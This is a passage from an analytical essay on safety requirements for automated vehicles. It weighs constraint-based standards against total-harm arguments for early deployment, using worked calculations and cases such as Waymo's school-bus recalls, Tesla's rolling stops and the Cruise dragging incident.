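The last requirement covers ethics and equity, including whether companies are open about crashes, whether they test unfinished vehicles in poor neighbourhoods, and whether they use human operators as "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for a system's failures. Koopman and Widen cite the Uber crash, in which the operator, but not the company, faced criminal charges.

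### The cost of waiting for a better vehicle

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made the best-known argument against demanding too much safety from automated vehicles before allowing them on the road. They compared policies that would allow the vehicles once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. Their model calculated road deaths over time from the share of miles automated vehicles drive and how safe those vehicles are. They varied how quickly people would adopt the vehicles and how quickly the technology would improve.

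In the short term, the 10% policy saved more lives than the stricter ones under nearly all of their assumptions, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives. In the long term, it saved more lives under every combination of assumptions, and the difference could reach over half a million.

A simpler calculation shows why waiting can lead to so many deaths. Suppose human drivers would cause 40,000 deaths a year. Automated vehicles drive 5% of all miles in the year they launch, and their share grows by five percentage points each year after that. In year 1 the technology is 10% safer than human drivers, and it improves by five percentage points a year, up to a maximum of 90%, whether or not anyone has launched it.

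| Launch | Safety advantage at launch | Lives saved over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10% | 296,000 |
| Year 2 | 15% | 274,000 |
| Year 14 | 75% | 49,000 |

The earliest launch saves only 200 lives in its first year, but delaying it by a year leads to about 22,000 more deaths over two decades because adoption stays a year behind throughout. Waiting leads to even more deaths if engineers learn faster from vehicles in everyday use. Lundgren also notes, without using a model, that slower adoption might lead to more deaths over time even if an early launch causes more at first.

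This is a serious objection to any requirement that delays a launch, including Koopman and Widen's. But the calculation assumes that officials know the vehicle is 10% safer. With the evidence available at launch, they might approve one that is actually 20% more dangerous, which would cause 400 extra deaths in the first year. The model also counts only total deaths, so it would record Goodall's vehicle as saving 900 lives and would not show that more pedestrians had died.

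### When a constraint costs lives

Koopman and Widen acknowledge in their paper on definitions that legal and ethical constraints may reduce a system's benefits and possibly even its net safety. Suppose the makers of Goodall's vehicle can redesign it to save 800 occupants a year without killing any additional pedestrians. Under the constraint, they must choose the redesigned vehicle, although 100 more people die each year than with the original. If the redesign takes three years, the delay results in another 2,700 deaths in total.

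Their main reply is that a company that advertises lives saved will have trouble defending itself after its car kills a child when an ordinary driver would have stopped. If the public then loses trust in automated vehicles, the technology saves fewer people. Koopman accepts that meeting the other constraints may mean saving "not-quite-as-many lives" at first, and expects companies to increase that number later.

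The earlier calculation can test this reply. Suppose a company that launches in year 1 causes a scandal, and adoption has to start again from nothing in year 3. About 44,000 more people would die over the 20 years. Delaying the launch by a year to prevent the scandal would result in about 22,000 more deaths. The delay is therefore worthwhile only if the early launch had at least an even chance of causing such a setback. With a longer setback, a smaller chance would be enough. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance, and Koopman and Widen do not offer one.

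An argument from public trust also supports constraints only as a means of saving more lives in the long run. Someone who wants to minimise total deaths can accept it and include the risk of a scandal in the calculation. The argument would no longer hold if people stopped minding that pedestrians were worse off. To defend the constraint in that case, Koopman and Widen would need a moral claim like those in the surgeon's case, that a stranger's survival does not make up for a pedestrian's death.

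That claim is stronger in some cases than in others. If everyone walks and rides about equally, Goodall's vehicle lowers each person's own risk, just as Harris's organ lottery does before anyone falls ill. The vehicle is much harder to justify to pedestrians who never ride, such as the poorer pedestrians in Koopman's example.

Koopman also denies that he is asking for perfection. A vehicle that causes no more total harm than human drivers has met that constraint, and he would not delay it for further improvement. This answers the objection that he wants nearly perfect cars, but not the objection that each extra constraint can cause its own delay. A one-year delay does much less harm than a thirteen-year delay, so the harm depends heavily on how difficult the constraints are to meet.

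### Which requirements have a pass mark

A constraint needs a pass/fail threshold, but the final summary in Koopman and Widen's paper does not give one for every item.

| Requirement | What the summary asks for | Is there a threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | No worse than comparable human driving | Yes, once someone chooses the baseline |
| Risk transfer | "Minimized", with none onto vulnerable groups | Only for vulnerable groups |
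| Negligent driving | "Vanishingly small" instances, plus skilled defensive driving | Not until someone sets a rate |
| Industry standards | Conformance | Yes |
| Unreasonable risk | Absent, or as low as reasonably practicable, for each behaviour | Yes, but setting it involves weighing costs |
| Ethics and equity | "Address" the issues | No |

An instruction to minimise something is an objective. If a company has to minimise both risk transfer and negligent driving, and reducing one increases the other, it must decide how much of one to accept for a given reduction in the other, which is the tradeoff that Koopman and Widen wanted to rule out. Similarly, one of the safety constraints in Leveson's list for TCAS requires warnings to cause "as little deviation as possible" from air traffic control's instructions, and no warning can definitely pass or fail that test.

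Koopman's later list is more precise. It allows "no substantive increase" in risk to any identifiable group of road users, and no behaviour that could lose a human driver their licence. He has also added a limit on total harm from the transport system. If automated vehicles are 20% safer per mile but cheap travel increases the total distance by 30%, deaths rise by 4%. Such a fleet would fail a test based on deaths per head of population even though it passed one based on deaths per mile. A reader of his essay objected that people value extra journeys, so some added risk might be worth accepting. This objection supports treating the limit on total harm as a tradeoff, and it seems more persuasive here than for a car that runs red lights.

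The rule on risk transfer also has a statistical problem. Suppose a vehicle poses the same risk as human drivers to each of 20 separate groups, and an analyst tests each group with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance that at least one group appears to be worse off is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With enough groups, almost any vehicle would appear to make at least one group worse off. Regulators would need to name the groups in advance and decide how large an increase in risk counts as substantive.

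The requirements can also conflict. Koopman and Widen imagine a study showing that rolling slowly through stop signs at empty junctions improves net safety because cars get hit from behind less often. They would still require a full stop. If the extra rear-end crashes from stopping made the vehicle less safe than human drivers overall, no version of it would meet both requirements. They suggest that companies lobby to change traffic laws they dislike, which is sensible but may take years. Koopman and Widen do not rank their requirements, whereas aircraft engineers settle some conflicts with an order of priority. When several cockpit alarms compete, warnings of dangerous wind come first, then warnings about the ground, then TCAS warnings about other aircraft.

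If no automated vehicle meets every requirement, companies cannot launch one and people continue to drive themselves. Human driving would fail several of the same requirements, since many people drive negligently and kill pedestrians. Because the requirements apply only to automated vehicles, strict ones can prolong the use of a more dangerous alternative. It is reasonable to expect more from a company's product than from an individual driver, partly because a company can fix a fault in every car at once. But whoever sets the requirements should count the deaths from human driving that continue while no automated vehicle meets them.

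Koopman wants the thresholds to satisfy all stakeholders, and he includes profitability among the constraints needed for practical success. He cannot mean that each stakeholder has a veto, because someone who opposes all automated vehicles could then block them. Some authority has to decide whose requirements count and how strict they should be. At present the manufacturer decides much of this, because UL 4600, an American standard for automated vehicles that Koopman originated, leaves the author of the safety case to define "safe".

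In *Safe, Ethical and Sustainable*, McDermid, Burton and Porter (2023) assume the opposite, that designers must make tradeoffs and should defend them openly. They identify a tension between maximising safety across all road users and respecting each person's equal right to safety. In their example, a city compares several designs for an automated transport service. The planners set out the benefits, the harms and the effects on people's control over their own lives, then argue about whether the distribution is fair. This process does not prevent an unfair choice, but it could help set Koopman and Widen's thresholds, which also require someone to decide how much protection each group should have.

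### What laws and companies require

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 contains several separate tests. A vehicle must be able to drive itself to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The Act also requires ministers to publish safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and at making Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be.

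A careful and competent driver is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes drunk and reckless people. The Act tests legality separately, so a manufacturer could not use a low crash rate to excuse a car that often runs red lights. But "acceptably low" still needs a number or a judgement. Neither aim mentions risk transfer, although the Law Commission had recommended guarding against it. The government asked for evidence on the principles in 2025 and planned to have the full system operating in the second half of 2027, so the Act's main tests would not apply in full until then.

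UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, has applied since 2021 in countries that adopted it. It covers cars that drive themselves on motorways, at first only up to 60 km/h and later up to 130 km/h. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. This test applies to individual crashes, so a system that causes such a crash fails it even if its overall record is good. UN negotiators had also been drafting a broader regulation for automated driving systems, with adoption planned for June 2026.

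Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, also uses a standard with several parts. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025) describes its twelve criteria for approving new software, which include predicted collision risk, obedience to traffic rules, and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists. Koopman and Widen criticise Waymo's public statements for relying mainly on comparisons with human drivers, and these criteria are closer to their own approach. However, Waymo has not published the numerical thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the criteria are or whether a release only just passed.

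Mobileye, the company behind Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, uses two requirements. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) require the average time between failures to be at least as good as in human statistics. They also require the system to eliminate unreasonable risk, because people expect drivers to avoid recklessness as well as accidents. In 2017, they had expected the public to demand a thousandfold improvement. The first requirement is much less strict than that, but the second adds a separate condition about how the car behaves.

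How strict that condition is depends on the boundary between reasonable and unreasonable risk. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua want the company that provides the driving system to disclose where it has drawn that boundary. The company would still set the boundary itself, though a regulator or customer could then object to it.

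## Robotaxis, school buses and emergency crews

Koopman and Widen illustrated their requirements mostly with imagined fleets that had good overall safety records but failed in specific ways. Waymo's robotaxis are now a real example. They crash far less often than human drivers, but they have repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped for children. Other automated cars have rolled through stop signs, blocked fire engines and, in one case, dragged an injured woman along a street. Some of these failures happened because the software was following a different safety rule.

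### Waymo's crash record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Both numbers include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The counts below are Waymo's or are calculated from its published rates. The intervals come from a standard calculation for rare events, which treats the human rate as exactly known.

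| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84 to 97% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74 to 94% |
| Injury crash, front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36 to 58% |

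Waymo produced this comparison itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require it to file, and it publishes the data so others can repeat the calculation. Its staff have also described the method in peer-reviewed journals. The human figures come from police records of passenger-car crashes on roads other than freeways. Waymo weights these figures toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but does not adjust for the time of day.

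Police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes involving human drivers, so Waymo raises the injury figure for human drivers to compensate. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, rather than 82%.

In a study with the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. The human average includes drunk drivers and many old cars. The age of the cars seems to explain little of the difference, since Waymo's cars still had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving cars from 2018 to 2021. Comparing Waymo with sober, attentive drivers is harder, because nobody records how many miles those drivers travel.

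The reduction is smallest for front-to-rear crashes. These make up about 17% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers but 48% of Waymo's, because other types fell more. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares such shares across all the companies that report driverless crashes. This method requires no mileage figures, but it cannot show whether crashes are rarer overall. The results agree with Waymo's earlier studies about which types of crash fell most.

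Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately. At the national rate that Koopman and Widen use, one death per 74 million miles, human drivers would have caused about 3.7 deaths over this distance. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a 12% chance of recording one death or none. Waymo's cars have been in a few fatal crashes, too few to estimate a rate. In one of them, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo.

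A car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to these totals. Waymo uses its internal approval process to decide whether its cars are safe enough, and does not present the comparison as proof that they are.

### Why the cars drove past stopped buses

American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped bus from a side street on the bus's right. The car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus near children getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side.

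NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), notes that Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles and was adding about two million a week. NHTSA took this mileage as a reason to think that similar incidents had probably happened before, rather than counting it in Waymo's favour.

Waymo explained the cause of the defect in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA. It had programmed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car forward to clear the path.

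A robotaxi could meet both requirements, because waiting at a proper distance does not delay a bus that is still loading children. Engineers could make waiting a constraint until the stop arm folded, and apply the rule about priority vehicles only when it did not conflict with waiting. Waymo's fix did roughly this, so that clearing the way no longer took priority over staying stopped.

Waymo approved the software repair on 30 October and installed it on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, before filing a recall on 10 December. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

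### Incidents after the repair

In a letter of 20 November, the Austin school district listed 19 incidents of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses since the start of the school year, including five in November after Waymo had updated its software. In one incident, a car passed a bus "only moments after a student crossed in front of the vehicle", while the student was still in the road, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026).

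Waymo finished installing the repair only three days before the letter, so the five November incidents alone do not show that it failed. Later violations are stronger evidence. After the district provided seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars, an official reported two or three more violations. By late January 2026 the district had recorded at least 24 incidents, according to dpa-AFX's *NTSB Probes Waymo Robotaxis After Reports Of Illegally Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). Schools in Atlanta had recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

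One of the January incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes an empty Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin on 12 January. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

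A software rule about staying stopped could not prevent this, because the system had accepted a human assistant's wrong answer about whether the rule applied. One mistake was enough to cause it, a weakness that the aviation rule on single faults addresses. Waymo could have required the car to wait until its own sensors detected the arm folding, whatever the assistant answered. But a false detection might then leave a car stuck behind a parked bus, so Waymo would need another way to resolve such cases, such as a second assistant.

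The NTSB began examining another case of a Waymo vehicle illegally passing a school bus, reported from an Austin bus on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* (2026). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the board's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars to examine whether a recall had worked. It had found that most of the school bus incidents it knew of happened after Waymo finished the repair. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a summary of the filing, reports that the total is confidential. If NHTSA's count includes the 14 incidents that the Austin district recorded before the five in November, at least 15 more must have followed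 the repair.

Those figures are compatible with a large improvement. The 14 incidents happened in about two and a half months of school, while the later ones could have come from about nine months of school and a larger fleet. If there were exactly 15 later incidents over those nine months, the monthly rate fell by about 70%. Someone who weighs violations against other goods would count that as progress, but Waymo would still not meet a requirement to stay stopped for every bus. In a statement reported by The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

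### What Waymo's record was used to defend

When Waymo announced the recall, it cited its record of twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians but also acknowledged the need to recognise failings in its cars' behaviour, Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports. It did not argue that its low crash rate made the violations acceptable, and used its safety record mainly to defend staying on the road. The Austin district had asked it to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that the cars obeyed the law. Waymo refused and called its repairs sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

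In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating at those times or planned to, and whether it would file a recall. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA also asked what could lead Waymo to ground its fleet, and when a remote assistant could let a car pass a stopped bus. NHTSA therefore did not let Waymo's good overall record excuse the fault, but it did not order the cars off the road during the repair.

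In January 2026, Waymo claimed more specifically that it performed better around school buses than human drivers. School Bus Fleet, a trade publication, reports that Austin recorded thousands of violations that school year, the vast majority by humans. Those counts do not show whether the claim is true, because there are far more human drivers. Suppose there were 5,000 violations and Waymo committed 24, or about 0.5%. Waymo would have the lower rate only if its cars made up more than 0.5% of the vehicles that encountered stopped buses.

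NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the figure needed to compare its cars with human drivers. Waymo has said that its cars handle thousands of these encounters a week across the country, but without a matching human rate, this does not show that they do better. A low overall rate of injury crashes is not evidence of how well they handle stopped school buses.

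### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla programmed some of its cars to break a traffic law. Its driver-assistance software, then called Full Self-Driving Beta, could drive through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. It did so only if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was good, and every road at the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The human driver still had to supervise.

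After meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the rolling-stop feature with a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, denied there was a safety problem, saying the cars slowed down and continued only when the way was clear.

Tesla's case resembles Koopman and Widen's hypothetical, in which a study finds that rolling slowly through stop signs is safer. Tesla had no such study, and an absence of known crashes in a limited test could not show whether the practice was safe. NHTSA pressed for a change without waiting for injuries. Unlike Waymo, Tesla chose the behaviour and had no comparable record of driverless operation to cite in its defence, but both companies had to file a recall.

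Tesla could meet both requirements by having its cars stop and then cross when the way was clear, which would take a few seconds longer. A full stop also helps when the software has missed someone, because it gives the sensors more time to detect the person and gives the person a chance to move away. At 5.6 mph, a car travels about 2.5 metres each second. If full stops increased rear-end crashes, Tesla could make the cars slow down earlier and more gradually, although that might not prevent every such crash.

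Turning off the feature did not solve the whole problem. In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars, partly because the software could still enter a junction with a stop sign without stopping completely.

### Cars in the way of fire engines

Robotaxi software often stops the car when it cannot find a safe way forward. This lowers the chance that the car will hit someone, but the stopped car can block people who need the road. Early one morning in April 2022, a San Francisco fire engine on its way to a fire moved into the oncoming lane to pass a double-parked garbage truck. An empty Cruise car coming the other way stopped but did not back up, and the fire engine got through only after the garbage truck's driver ran back and moved his truck.

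By August 2023, the city's fire department had reported 55 incidents in which driverless cars interfered with its crews, and a later count reached 74. Some cars stopped in front of fire engines or stations, while others drove into emergency scenes or near hoses. The reports show a recurring problem, but not how often robotaxis caused no problems or how long each delay lasted. In one case, the department reported that two stopped Cruise cars had delayed an ambulance carrying an injured pedestrian, who later died. Cruise denied that its cars had blocked the ambulance.

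Crash statistics miss most of this harm. Waymo counts a collision if another vehicle hits one of its stopped cars, but not a death in a building caused by a fire engine arriving late.

A better design could often have prevented both collisions and obstruction. The Cruise car that met the fire engine could have reversed slowly if the road behind it was clear. Companies can also let firefighters drive the cars, give them a direct line to remote staff, and keep cars away from an emergency once dispatchers report it. A California law passed in 2024 provides for these reports and gives companies two minutes to direct their cars away from the area. But if traffic has blocked a car from behind, it may have no safe way to clear the road, and a human driver would be stuck too.

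California's regulators responded differently. On 10 August 2023, the Public Utilities Commission voted to let Cruise and Waymo expand their paid services in San Francisco despite the fire department's objections. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles then asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the department's investigation, and Cruise agreed.

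### When many cars stop at once

A whole fleet of stopped cars can block a district, which is worse than the nuisance a single stopped car usually causes. The night after the commission's vote, about ten Cruise cars stopped in San Francisco's North Beach. Cruise blamed a music festival for overloading the wireless network that connected the cars to remote staff.

A larger stranding followed on 20 December 2025, when about 130,000 customers in San Francisco lost power and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars normally treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and the company says they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing. So many requests came at once that replies were slow, and cars waiting at junctions blocked traffic. Waymo suspended its service in the city.

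Suppose the assistants can answer 20 requests a minute and cars normally send five. During a power failure the cars send 30, so the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour 300 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new request waits 15 minutes for an answer. A check that works well for one car can fail for the whole fleet when many cars need it at once, because they all rely on the same staff.

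If a car's software reliably recognises a dark junction and yields to other vehicles, the car can cross safely without asking a remote assistant. Waymo announced that it would send its cars information about power failures so that they could cross with less delay. That change meets both requirements only if the software makes few mistakes without the human check. Human checks can also introduce mistakes, as the remote assistant's answer in Austin shows, so adding more of them would not necessarily make the cars safer. Waymo could also keep cars out of an area without power, though those already there would still have to leave.

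### The Cruise car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software wrongly identified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph before stopping again. She survived with severe injuries.

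Pulling over after a minor collision keeps a car from blocking traffic and protects its passengers from other vehicles. Here the requirement to clear the road conflicted with the more urgent one not to move with an injured person underneath. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, found that one of the car's cameras captured the woman's legs, but the software did not keep track of her after the impact. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known about the impact and not driven on without checking.

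Cruise could have required the car to stay still after any possible collision with a person until someone had confirmed that it was safe to move. In November 2023, it recalled 950 cars to update their software, and said that the car would have remained stationary with the update. Under such a rule, some cars will block a lane for longer after a harmless bump. A remote assistant or a police officer can shorten that delay, but clearing the lane faster cannot undo a severe injury.

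Cruise estimated that, without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The human drivers in Waymo's comparison had a serious crash about once every 4.8 million miles. A fleet with this fault could therefore still have fewer serious crashes overall than human drivers. That would not justify leaving the fault in place, because Cruise could repair it without making the cars less safe in other situations.

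### Repairing a fault or grounding a fleet

Human drivers also illegally pass school buses, roll through stop signs and block ambulances, and cities do not ban human driving in response. In the Austin incident of 12 January, four other vehicles passed the bus before the Waymo car did. It would be inconsistent to demand that robotaxis never make a mistake while ignoring the same behaviour by human drivers.

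This reply is a stronger argument against grounding a fleet than against repairing it, since a company can fix every car at once. If human drivers also endanger children at bus stops, that is a reason to enforce the law against them too.

Grounding a fleet can cause more harm than it prevents. Waymo estimates that its cars, which drive more than four million miles a week, prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days. During the NHTSA investigation, they were driving about two million miles a week. If Waymo had instead grounded its whole fleet from the day the investigation opened until Waymo finished installing the repair, the cars would have missed about nine million miles. By Waymo's rates, average human drivers would have had about 27 more injury crashes than Waymo's cars over that distance, including about two serious ones. The actual increase would probably have been smaller,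 because some robotaxi miles are empty and some passengers would have taken a bus or stayed at home.

The Austin district made a much narrower request. Suppose Waymo drives 400,000 miles a week in Austin, spread evenly through the day. Suspending its whole Austin service for four hours on each school day would remove about 48,000 of those miles a week. If average human drivers covered them instead, Austin would have about one extra injury crash every eight weeks and one extra serious-injury crash about every 120 weeks. Stopping only around schools would add even fewer crashes.

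The suspension might still increase total harm. The Austin district recorded about 1.5 violations a week before its letter. For the suspension to prevent as many serious injuries as it caused, each violation it stopped would need to have had about a 0.5% chance of seriously injuring a child. Nobody knows the actual chance. The replacement drivers might also pass some school buses illegally, which would reduce the benefit.

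An argument for the suspension based only on total harm would therefore be uncertain. The district instead wanted to keep children from bearing an illegal risk while Waymo tested its repairs. Children who walk also benefit from fewer pedestrian crashes, so passengers were not the only ones the robotaxis made safer. But children could have kept most of that benefit if Waymo had changed its routes or hours.

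Waymo has also restricted its service because of how its cars behaved on flooded roads, a fault that led it to recall nearly 3,800 of them in 2026. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), it tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps as interim measures before starting the recall. Such restrictions protect people until engineers have a lasting repair, without removing a safer fleet from every street.

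Grounding a fleet is easier to justify when regulators cannot rely on the company's account of a fault. On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, mainly on the grounds that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. The department said Cruise had not shown it the part of the video where the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this, but a law firm hired by Cruise later found that its staff had failed to point out the dragging to regulators. In 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

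Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days after the suspension, and General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024. Waymo continued to expand, so the scandal did not stop the adoption of robotaxis in general or cause the wider loss of public trust that Koopman and Widen feared.
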